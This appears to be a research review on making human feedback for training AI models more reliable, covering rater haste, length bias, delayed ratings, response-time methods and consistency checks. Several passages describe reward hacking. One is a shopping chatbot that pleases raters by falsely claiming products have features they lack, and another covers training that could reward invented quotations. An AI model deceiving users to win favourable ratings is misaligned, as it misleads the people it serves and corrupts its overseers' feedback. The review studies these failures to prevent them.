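Someone who picks the better of two answers can rely on an overall impression instead of judging each quality. With a rubric, the rater scores each quality separately. *JudgmentBench* compared the two methods by having 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. The researchers had told the AI system to write excellent, good and intermediate versions, so they knew which version was supposed to be better.

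The lawyers picked the better of two versions 66.9% of the time. When they used a rubric, the better version got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring with the rubric also took longer, a median of 4.7 minutes per judgment compared with 1.9 for a choice. One likely reason for the poor result is that the rubrics were too coarse, since the two versions got the same score on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

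The lawyers probably skimmed when choosing between versions. In half of the pairs, one version was at least 595 words longer than the other. At an ordinary speed, a person can read only about 460 words in 1.9 minutes. Each lawyer compared the same three versions in pairs, so some of the text was familiar, but the times still look short.

Because the better version was nearly always the longer one, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent version and replaced the other with a new one that was longer. The share of choices for the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To estimate how much length had mattered, the researchers assumed that it helped the excellent version at first as much as it hurt it later. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

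50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage, though the uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 43% to 94%. The lawyers may have had good reasons to prefer longer work, since it can cover more exceptions and risks. The follow-up included only choices, so it doesn't tell us whether a rubric would have made length matter less.

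Changing the wording of the question takes almost no effort. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes in a delivery game. A route can be better because it earns more points or because the driver makes better decisions. The researchers illustrate the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket is a mistake either way.

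One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the question about outcomes shifted choices slightly towards routes that earned more points. The question about decisions had no clear effect. The researchers then learned a reward function from each group's choices. Both specific questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral one, provided the learning method assumed the same standard as the question.

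Showing people how each route scored on one of these standards had a stronger effect, even though nobody told them to use the scores. Teaching people to calculate the scores also changed their choices. But when they moved to a different game, only those who had learned to count points kept using their standard. Those who had learned the harder calculation reported more trouble concentrating.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted choices that fit their learning method, not more thoughtful ones, and they did not test chatbots. Still, a developer could easily try asking raters "Which answer would you rather rely on?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?"

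### Making people think first

Requiring raters to spend a minimum time on each judgment is the most direct remedy for haste, but there is little evidence about how well it works. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each meal and choose a substitute. A simulated AI system suggested which ingredient to replace, and was right three-quarters of the time.

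Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to wait 30 seconds, make their own choice, or click a button. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt automatic acceptance. The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
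| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI system got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%, but people still did much better on those questions when they had no AI suggestion. Cognitive forcing made no real difference to overall accuracy, presumably because more sceptical participants also rejected some good suggestions.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so there is no reason to think the wait worked better than the button. The study took 15 minutes on average for 26 questions, or about 35 seconds each, so a 30-second wait would add a lot of time to such short tasks. People also gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, which would be a problem for a site that depends on volunteers.

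Developers can also require raters to give reasons. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 online workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement. The workers then reread each text, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, and explained how their own background had shaped their view. One worker first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly.

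The task took an average of 32 minutes, or 16 minutes per text, including some introductory exercises about identity. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their minds after just rereading the text. The instructions also drew attention to identity, which may have suggested some of the objections.

Some workers avoided the extra effort, including one whose entire explanation was "Women". Others found it upsetting to recall discrimination. A written reason is also weak evidence of careful thought, since some participants in Wu's experiment with swapped answers wrote convincing reasons for answers they had rejected.

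### A reflective dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used a language model, GPT-3.5, to help people work out what they wanted. The system first showed each person several varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asked them to judge each one and give reasons. It then guessed which features the person was basing their judgments on and suggested others to consider. Anyone who changed their mind could revise their judgments once.

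Next, the system asked about the case it was least sure of. If p is the model's probability that the person would approve of the behaviour, and 1 − p the probability that they would not, its uncertainty was

1 − |p − (1 − p)|

At p = 0.55 the uncertainty is 0.9, and at p = 0.95 it is 0.1, so the system would ask about the first case. After the dialogue, GPT-3.5 served as the person's reward model, reading the whole conversation and predicting their verdict on new cases. The researchers did not adjust GPT-3.5 or use its predictions to train an agent.

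The researchers ran two studies. In one, nine people faced dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. In the other, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples in a simple game behaved respectfully. For comparison, GPT-3.5 also made predictions from examples and explanations alone, without the reflective part of the dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on each person's quick labels.

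| | Moral Machine | Respectful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of dialogue | 18 min 28 s | 15 min 57 s |
| Accuracy with the reflective dialogue | 65% | 68% |
| Accuracy without the reflective part | 53% | 59% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on 30 quick labels | 79% | 59% |
| Approximate time to give 30 labels | 7 min | 8 min |

For the Moral Machine, the reflective dialogue improved accuracy by 12 percentage points, with a plausible range of 4 to 27. But seven minutes of quick labelling produced a better reward model than the 18-minute dialogue, possibly because the network received each dilemma as a tidy list of 26 numbers. The dialogue did better than quick labelling in the apple-picking game, where people's ideas of respect varied more and often depended on a sequence of moves.

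It isn't clear that the dialogue produced more considered preferences. The researchers tested GPT-3.5's predictions against labels that participants gave after the dialogue, at about 14 to 16 seconds per case, so a higher score means GPT-3.5 better predicted people's quick judgments. It may have done better simply because the longer conversation gave it more information about each person.

Everyone took part in the dialogue before labelling, so we also can't compare their labels with those of people who had not reflected. Some participants told interviewers that the dialogue had changed their idea of respect, and seven of the 21 went back to revise their first verdicts. Only one of the nine people in the Moral Machine study did so.

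### Training people's first answers

The methods so far add time to each judgment or to collecting each person's preferences. A lesson adds time only at the start, and may improve raters' quick judgments. In earlier experiments, practice and feedback did little to improve people's answers to the bat-and-ball problem, but short explanations seem to work much better.

In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave 147 French speakers three kinds of reasoning puzzle, including versions of the bat-and-ball problem. After each puzzle in a practice session, a randomly chosen group read a short explanation that gave the right answer and showed why the tempting answer was wrong. The other group solved the same practice puzzles without explanations.

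The researchers tested both groups with the two-response design, so participants first answered under a deadline of 3 to 8 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. The accuracy of these hurried answers rose from 37.8% to 82.8% in the group given explanations, and from 32.8% to 39.2% in the other group. When the group given explanations could reconsider without a time limit, their accuracy was only slightly higher, at 84.2%.

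On puzzles where the obvious answer was correct, both groups' hurried answers were right about 90% of the time, before and after the practice session, so participants had not simply learned to distrust their first thought. A lesson for raters would need the same check, because raters taught only that long answers can be padded might start to reject long answers that deserved to win. The lesson should therefore include examples of good long answers as well as padded ones.

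A 15-minute lesson would add 1.5% to the time a rater spends on 1,000 one-minute comparisons. But Franiatte and colleagues tested people immediately after the lesson, on puzzles that the same rule could solve, so the benefit might not last or carry over to rating AI responses. A similar lesson might help raters spot padding or false confidence, but it could not teach them every fact they need, such as whether glass flows.

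### Asking later

Sometimes raters can't give a well-informed judgment until they have acted on an answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks for a rating immediately after a chatbot conversation and again when the person later opens an email on a similar topic. For example, an email confirming a hotel booking might prompt someone to reconsider earlier travel advice.

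Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, which were 44 hours apart on average.

| What people rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Almost all of this points towards a less favourable view, but the statistical evidence is much weaker than it looks. If the 29 changes in clarity ratings had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all of them being decreases would be about one in 500 million, yet the researchers report a p-value of 0.068. They probably tested one average per person, and perhaps only a few people changed their ratings. Only trust had a p-value below 0.05 (0.045), and one such result among five tests is not strong evidence.

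Ratings that start near the top of a five-point scale also have more room to fall than to rise. BITE itself may have made people more critical. One participant said that the repeated questions made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed. A group that rated the same conversations twice without acting on them would have helped separate these effects from the influence of consequences.

The interviews give clearer examples of what people can learn by waiting. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then found out from one of them that it no longer applied. Thinking for longer about ChatGPT's answer would probably not have revealed this. Another participant raised their ratings of a conversation about a school project, for relevance and accuracy, after reading several papers.

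BITE identifies related emails by their shared words, so it can miss consequences or ask about an unrelated event. About 69% of the conversations were about homework, so the study provides limited evidence about other uses. Participants received $40 to $100 each, or roughly $4.50 to $11 per conversation with two ratings, although the payment also covered a daily diary. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings.

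Simulating the consequences avoids the wait. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot this way. The chatbot could see a table of product features that its customers could not. For example, a customer might want an 8K television when none of the three on offer had that resolution. The chatbot could please the customer by falsely claiming that one did, but only until the television arrived.

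The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase, when the rater knew whether the product met the customer's needs. A language model played the customers and raters in both cases. The researchers then had 200 people try the two versions in the same kind of imaginary shop. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable.

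| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

An unsuitable purchase was worth −1, no purchase was worth 0, and a suitable purchase had a positive value that was highest for the cheapest suitable product. On average, people who used the first chatbot would therefore have been better off buying nothing, though they initially rated it as highly as the second.

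An immediate rating depends on what a customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. In the simulation, the product's features determine the outcome whatever the chatbot says about them. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no reason to mislead the rater. But such a simulation can still reward bad advice. If it wrongly predicts that a useless medicine will work, a chatbot will score well by recommending it.

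This is one of the few experiments in which researchers changed when raters gave feedback, trained models on that feedback and then tested the models with people. But the training feedback came from simulated raters, and the shop is unusually simple because a table of features determines whether a purchase is good. Customers also couldn't see the table however long they took, so haste didn't cause the problem.

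### Helping people check

A search engine can help raters who lack the knowledge to judge an answer. For harder questions, an AI system could point out possible errors in an answer. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more elaborate method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case.

The danger is that the helper may persuade the rater of something false. We can use the results from Buçinca and colleagues to estimate how reliable a helper has to be. Their overall figures imply that when the AI system was right, about 72% of people who saw its suggestion immediately found the correct ingredient, compared with 40% of people without AI. When it was wrong, the figures were 8% and 49%. If the helper is right with probability a, it improves people's accuracy when

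0.72a + 0.08(1 − a) > 0.40a + 0.49(1 − a)

which means a must be above about 56%. With cognitive forcing, the same calculation gives about 45%, because people accept fewer wrong suggestions. Both figures assume that people would trust a less reliable helper just as much. That may not be far wrong: in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, many participants kept following an assistant that they knew was often mistaken.

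A helper that passes this test before training may still fail later. Suppose it catches most false statistics but misses invented quotations. Training on the assisted ratings would then penalize false statistics but reward persuasive invented quotations, so the model could start inventing quotations more often. Developers would need to keep testing the helper on answers from the latest version of the model.

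When training the helper, developers should reward it for finding real errors rather than for winning the rater's agreement. This requires some cases with known answers.

Having raters reach their own verdict before they see any help may offer some protection. In Zhou's experiment, an AI judge that had to commit to its own answer first accepted hardly any wrong answers. People who chose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion benefited much less, though their task was less precise and they were perhaps less able to work out the answer themselves.

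### One slow rating or twenty quick ones?

Whether slow, considered ratings are worth the extra time depends on how biased quick ones are. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of people who would prefer the shorter of two answers after careful thought. A quick rating takes one minute, and a slow one takes twenty. Assume for now that slow ratings are unbiased and that quick ones understate the true share by b.

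The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus the variance due to chance. For a choice between two answers that divides people about evenly, the variance of a single rating is 0.25, and it shrinks in proportion to the number of ratings. With T minutes to spend,

error with quick ratings = b² + 0.25/T

error with slow ratings = 0.25/(T/20) = 5/T

Slow ratings are therefore more accurate when T is greater than 4.75/b².

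| Bias of quick ratings | Budget above which slow ratings win | Ratings that this budget buys |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 2 hours | 119 quick or 6 slow |
| 10 points | 8 hours | 475 quick or 24 slow |
| 5 points | 32 hours | 1,900 quick or 95 slow |
| 1 point | 792 hours | 47,500 quick or 2,375 slow |

A larger budget favours slow ratings, because collecting more quick ones would not remove their bias. Replacing quick ratings with fewer slow ones never helps if the quick ratings have no bias, or if the bias is just as large after twenty minutes, as it might be for raters who can't check the answer.

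A quicker method can be worthwhile even if it removes only part of the bias. Suppose spending an extra 30 seconds on each one-minute rating reduced the bias from 5 points to 4. The 90-second ratings would be more accurate than the one-minute ratings once total rating time exceeded about 2 hours and 20 minutes, and more accurate than the twenty-minute ratings until it reached about 48 hours. Above that, the remaining 4 points of bias would outweigh the advantage of having more ratings.

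Training a reward model is more complicated because the model has to learn about thousands of prompts. Twenty quick ratings can cover twenty prompts, while one slow rating covers only one. But raters may favour length by a similar amount on many topics. If so, a developer could measure the bias with a few hundred slow ratings and use quick ones for everything else, but would need to correct the quick ratings statistically.

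## Can quick feedback be corrected after it is collected?

The simplest correction is to measure how much quick and slow ratings differ in a sample, then subtract the difference. Suppose raters prefer the longer answer in 60% of 10,000 quick comparisons. The developer then has raters judge another 400 comparisons twice, once quickly and once with plenty of time and a search engine. If they choose the longer answer 9 percentage points less often the second time, the corrected estimate is 60 − 9 = 51%.

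The accuracy of this estimate depends on how often individual raters change their minds. If 12% switch to the shorter answer and 3% to the longer one, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The 400 slow ratings alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points, so the quick ratings help. But if 32% of choices change, with the same net shift of 9 points, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the quick ratings or give them much less weight. That much switching is plausible, since the ten people who repeated comparisons of AI answers after three days changed 32% of their choices.

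A developer who corrects only the average also can't tell which of the long answers should have won. To identify them, an algorithm has to predict which answer people would choose in each comparison after careful thought.

### Predicting slow answers from fast ones

Evans and colleagues built a dataset to test such predictions. In one task, volunteers gave the probability that a numerical claim was true, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. In the other task, they judged claims by American politicians and could search the web. Its three stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

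The researchers collected 18,577 judgments of 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 judgments of 1,769 political claims. They had tried paid workers in a pilot study but struggled to find a payment scheme that discouraged both looking up answers and answering 50% every time.

The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow answer to a particular question. The researchers hid most of the slow answers during training to imitate a developer who can collect only a few. In the most extreme version, training included slow answers for only 3% of person-question pairs. The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

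| Prediction method | Estimates, all slow answers | Estimates, 3% of slow answers | Politics, all slow answers | Politics, 3% of slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Finding patterns shared across people and questions | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Predict the truth with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

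An error of 0.098 means that predictions typically missed by about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. The best method for the estimates kept about two-thirds of that modest advantage with only 3% of the slow answers. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely mainly on quick judgments, but the comparison did not include an algorithm trained on the slow answers alone, so we can't tell how much the fast ones contributed. The researchers also hid the person's own fast answer in about 80% of the test cases, so the algorithms had to rely mostly on other people's answers.

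Using the true answers to predict people's considered judgments worked worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong even after several minutes. An algorithm that predicts these judgments well will therefore reproduce the mistakes in them.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. Participants could stop early, so some "slow" answers may have taken only 30 seconds. The researchers also couldn't reliably tell differences in skill from noise, and they had too few questions for an algorithm to learn which ones people find hard. They recommend using tasks in which each bit of extra research improves the answer, and collecting far more data per person.

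The language models that Evans and colleagues tried in 2018 overfitted the small dataset. Current models can answer many more questions about whales and American politics, so they should be better at predicting when research would change someone's mind. But a developer could often use such a model to check a factual claim directly. Predicting considered judgments would be more useful for questions with no answer to look up, such as whether someone would still value a piece of advice after thinking it over. Evans and colleagues tried something similar by asking researchers how useful various papers were for their work, but did not get enough data.

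### What response times add

Another approach uses the time each rater took. In the drift-diffusion model, where a rater gathers evidence until one answer is far enough ahead, choices and times together reveal how strong a preference is. Count a choice of answer A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. With the boundaries at ±½, as before,

strength of preference = ½ × average choice / average time

When A was slightly better, raters chose it 73% of the time, so the average choice was 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. With an average time of 0.231, the formula correctly gives a strength of 1. When A was clearly better, the average choice was 0.905 and the average time was 0.151, so the formula gives a strength of 3.

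Response times are most useful when raters nearly always agree. Suppose the true strength of preference is 6 in one comparison and 10 in another. In both cases, 100 raters would probably all choose A, so their choices couldn't distinguish the two comparisons, but their average response times of 0.083 and 0.050 could. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this advantage in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* and find that response times add little when preferences are weak. This limits their use for correcting hasty feedback, because wrong labels on close comparisons did the most damage in Wu's experiment with swapped labels.

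Response times can also help when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer A, with a strength of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a strength of 4. A wins about 52% of the votes, but the average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favours B. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and response times together can recover this average, even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. Raters who strongly prefer B tend to choose quickly, and the method gives quick choices more weight.

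Response times are noisy, so a method that relies on them needs some protection against errors. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training objective in which small errors in the estimated average times have very little effect on the learned scores. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a few examples of a new rater's choices are not always enough for a model to adapt to that rater. It also proves that adding response times solves this problem if raters behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

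| Work | Main assumption | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Drift-diffusion model, with preferences that are a weighted sum of known features | Simulations based on three datasets of human choices | Fewer mistakes in finding a person's favourite option |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Drift-diffusion model, with the same preferences for all raters | Simulated choices and times for AI-generated images | Lower error than with choices alone |
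| Kaufmann and colleagues | A rater chooses faster when the preference is stronger, for texts of similar length | Simulated times, and real times for comparisons of AI answers | Matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data in simulations, but no benefit from real times |
| Echenique and colleagues | Drift-diffusion model, with different preferences but equal caution | Simulations, and 13,793 real choices between money now and later | Somewhat closer to the average preference than with choices alone |

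Of the four, only Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times for AI answers. They ranked comparisons by speed, but only against others made by the same rater on texts of similar length. They then trained a reward model to score the two answers further apart when the rater had chosen faster. On a general test of reward models, this model scored 47.2%, compared with 47.7% for a version trained on random rankings and 52.6% for ordinary training.

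The recorded times may explain this result, because they included the time raters spent explaining their choices and judging other qualities. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how much four raters agreed, the score rose to 55.6%. Information about preference strength can therefore improve a reward model, but these response times were a poor source of it.

The real choices that Echenique and colleagues studied were simpler than comparisons of AI answers. They used these choices to estimate how much people cared about the amount of money relative to the delay. If these two weights are treated as a direction on a plane, the estimate that included response times was about 4 degrees from the target, and the one from choices alone was 6 or 7 degrees away. The improvement is small in absolute terms because the estimate from choices alone was already close.

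Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models do not include response times, though recording them would be easy. Developers therefore can't apply these methods to most of the feedback they already have.

### When speed is misleading

These methods can go badly wrong if raters are quick because they are careless. In the earlier example, careless raters chose the slightly better answer 62% of the time and took 0.061 time units on average. If we apply the formula without knowing that they were careless, we get

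½ × 0.245 / 0.061 ≈ 2

The true strength is 1, but the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the choices, would give 0.5. Carelessness therefore makes a preference look too weak if we use choices alone, and too strong if we also use response times.

Echenique and colleagues avoid this problem in their main analysis by assuming that all raters are equally cautious, and they list this as a limitation. Kaufmann and colleagues compare raters only with themselves, which would handle someone who is careless all the time but not someone who becomes careless towards the end of a shift.

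Surface cues can cause more serious errors when a method treats speed as a sign of strong preference. In the earlier example with invented numbers, most raters who stopped early chose answer B on surface cues alone. Such a method would score B as much better and strengthen the bias it was supposed to correct.

Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work, where people's attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out bad data. This could show that a rater never reached the last paragraph of an answer, but most people who click a thumbs-up at home would presumably not agree to have their eyes tracked.

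### Giving suspect choices less weight

Developers can also try to identify unreliable choices without using times. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates how reliable each crowdworker is. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it multiplies the score difference d by a number β between −1 and 1:

probability that the worker prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

A worker with β = 1 usually picks the answer with the higher score, one with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a negative β tends to pick the answer with the lower score. The method estimates the scores and every worker's β together.

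The choices alone can't determine the scores and β values, because reversing the sign of every score and every β would fit the choices equally well. One way to resolve this is to assume that most workers are reliable. But if most of them favour longer responses, the method will treat length as quality and the few careful workers as unreliable.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one comparison to the next. They ask an AI judge how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. If D is that probability, then

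β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ sets how much suspicion it takes to reduce a choice's weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Early in training, when the scores are still about equal, a choice's influence on them is proportional to β.

The Linda puzzle illustrates the kind of bias Horter and colleagues have in mind. Linda studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. Asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people pick the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The judge takes into account which answer the rater chose, so a rater who gets the puzzle right keeps full influence. Horter and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Singhal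 and colleagues, which used signs such as clicks and time spent to reduce the weight of every choice in a difficult comparison, including the correct ones.

The researchers constructed the preference data themselves instead of collecting choices from raters. They took questions designed to reveal cognitive biases, paired each correct answer with a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of the training data. The table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer on the larger of two datasets, which covers 29 biases. Before training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

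| Share of labels favouring the biased answer | Correct answers with β = 1 throughout | Correct answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Three-quarters | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| Five-sixths | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Using the same lower β for every comparison did not help, because the biased choices were still the majority. Varying β between comparisons can let the correct answer win even when it is in the minority. With the values above, three biased choices have a combined weight of 0.15, while one correct choice has a weight of 0.95.

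The method works because the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the method improved accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the method improved accuracy by at most 1 point. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training directly on the judge's own choices, so it is unclear whether the simulated human labels contributed anything.

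This method would be harder to use on ordinary feedback. Horter and colleagues used questions with known answers to set k and θ, and to correct the judge on biases where it was consistently wrong, but there are no known answers for tone or helpfulness. To correct for length, the judge would have to work out whether a rater chose a long answer for its length or its content, and many AI judges favour long answers themselves.

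Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences could be paternalistic. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence is stronger for the Linda puzzle than for a simple preference for detailed answers.

### Are consistent raters better raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues look for unreliable ratings by checking whether people are consistent when they rate the same AI reply more than once. They sort ratings into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each. The examples in the table are scores out of 100 that one person gave the same reply on different occasions.

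| Kind of response | What it means | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, based on what comes to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
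| Measurement artifact | The task failed to capture what the rater thinks | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political opinion | Use it for training |

The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement artifacts, and one case as a genuine preference. These percentages don't measure how common each kind is in general, because the researchers selected cases in which people were inconsistent.

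Ghafouri and colleagues also relied on the content to classify the ratings. They counted inconsistent scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little reason to have a preference. But a rater in a hurry could produce the same scores. They reply that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. The checks rule out people who weren't reading at all, but someone can pass one and still rush.

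One proposal is to test the consistency of people's judgments in four ways. A developer can ask the same question later, reword it, change the order of the answers, or ask several questions about the same value. In a dataset about harmful prompts, the same person's ratings of prompts that meant the same thing but used different words differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

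As mentioned earlier, removing the less consistent raters from this dataset changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but the dataset has no independent measure of harm, so we can't tell whether the new verdicts are better. Removing raters at random would also have changed some close verdicts.

More consistent raters strongly tended to give higher harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. The way the researchers measured consistency could explain part of this. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 will rarely be 15 points away from their own earlier rating, so they will look consistent even if they read very little.

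The same problem would arise if a developer filtered preference comparisons for consistency. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice next week, or after the developer rewords the prompt or swaps the order of the answers. A careful rater may waver when two answers are about equally good, so the filter could keep the rater who favors length and remove the careful one. To detect the preference for length, a developer has to vary the length of the answers with controlled edits, or include pairs in which the longer answer is known to be worse.

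Consistency tests help find people who click at random or have no real view, but they can't detect a rater who always interprets "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something broader. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance. Developers could measure it with little extra effort by repeating a few items. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

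### Reward models that reason before scoring

A reasoning reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. It can redo a calculation or look for contradictions that a hurried rater would have missed, without taking any of the rater's time. But if it is trained on hurried ratings, more reasoning may only make it better at predicting those ratings.

In the church windows example, a reward model that correctly determines that the glass didn't flow will match only 27% of the hurried raters' labels. Training that rewards agreement with those labels will therefore favour a model that chooses the long answer, regardless of its reasoning.

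Extra reasoning also has limits when the task is to judge whether something is right or wrong. In *OSReward* (2026), AI judges evaluated how well AI systems carried out tasks on a computer. Letting the judges think longer improved the weakest by a few percentage points but barely helped the best. Judges also changed 6–9% of their verdicts when evaluating the same input again, so a small difference in a single verdict may be due to chance.

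Combining several judges did not help either. At least one judge was right in 99% of cases, but voting couldn't identify which one. As with human raters, extra thinking seems to help a judge that has thought too little, but helps less when mistakes have other causes.

How a judge reasons may matter more than how long it takes. In Zhou's experiment, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers only when it had to commit to its own answer first. This works for mathematics, where the judge can compare two final answers, but it is less clear how to do the same for essays or advice.

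If the test labels also come from hurried raters, a benefit from reasoning could look like a loss of accuracy. To detect the benefit, a developer would need to compare the results with known answers or careful judgments.

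## Is a considered judgment always the better target?

Correcting quick ratings towards slow ones makes sense only if the slow ones are a better guide. Early writing on how to make AI systems do what people want often assumed they were. In 2014, Christiano, who later helped to establish RLHF, proposed an agent that would take whichever action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell expected biases and gaps in knowledge to make people's direct answers unreliable, so they suggested aiming for the judgments people would reach after reflection.

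There is a good case for targeting considered judgments. A rater with an hour and a search engine can use everything a rater with one minute can, plus whatever they find in the extra time. People also tend to prefer the judgments they make when better informed. Someone who learns that the story about flowing glass is a myth seldom wishes they had stayed with the long answer. Polish should also sway considered judgments less, because a confident tone doesn't change what a search engine finds or whether a television has the promised resolution. But this protection comes mostly from checking. The raters behind Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet training on their judgments still produced answers that misled people.

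### Jams and posters

The best-known evidence that thinking can make judgments worse is a study of strawberry jam, Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), which compared 49 students' preferences with experts' ratings. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams of varying quality, then half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who wrote about their subject had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts', compared with only 0.11 for those who analysed the jams.

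Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to the wrong qualities. A student may mention that a jam is chunky because that is easy to put into words, then give chunkiness too much weight. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Evaluating many attributes can also make the options seem more alike. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have had a similar problem, since their rubric scores often did not distinguish between two versions of a document.

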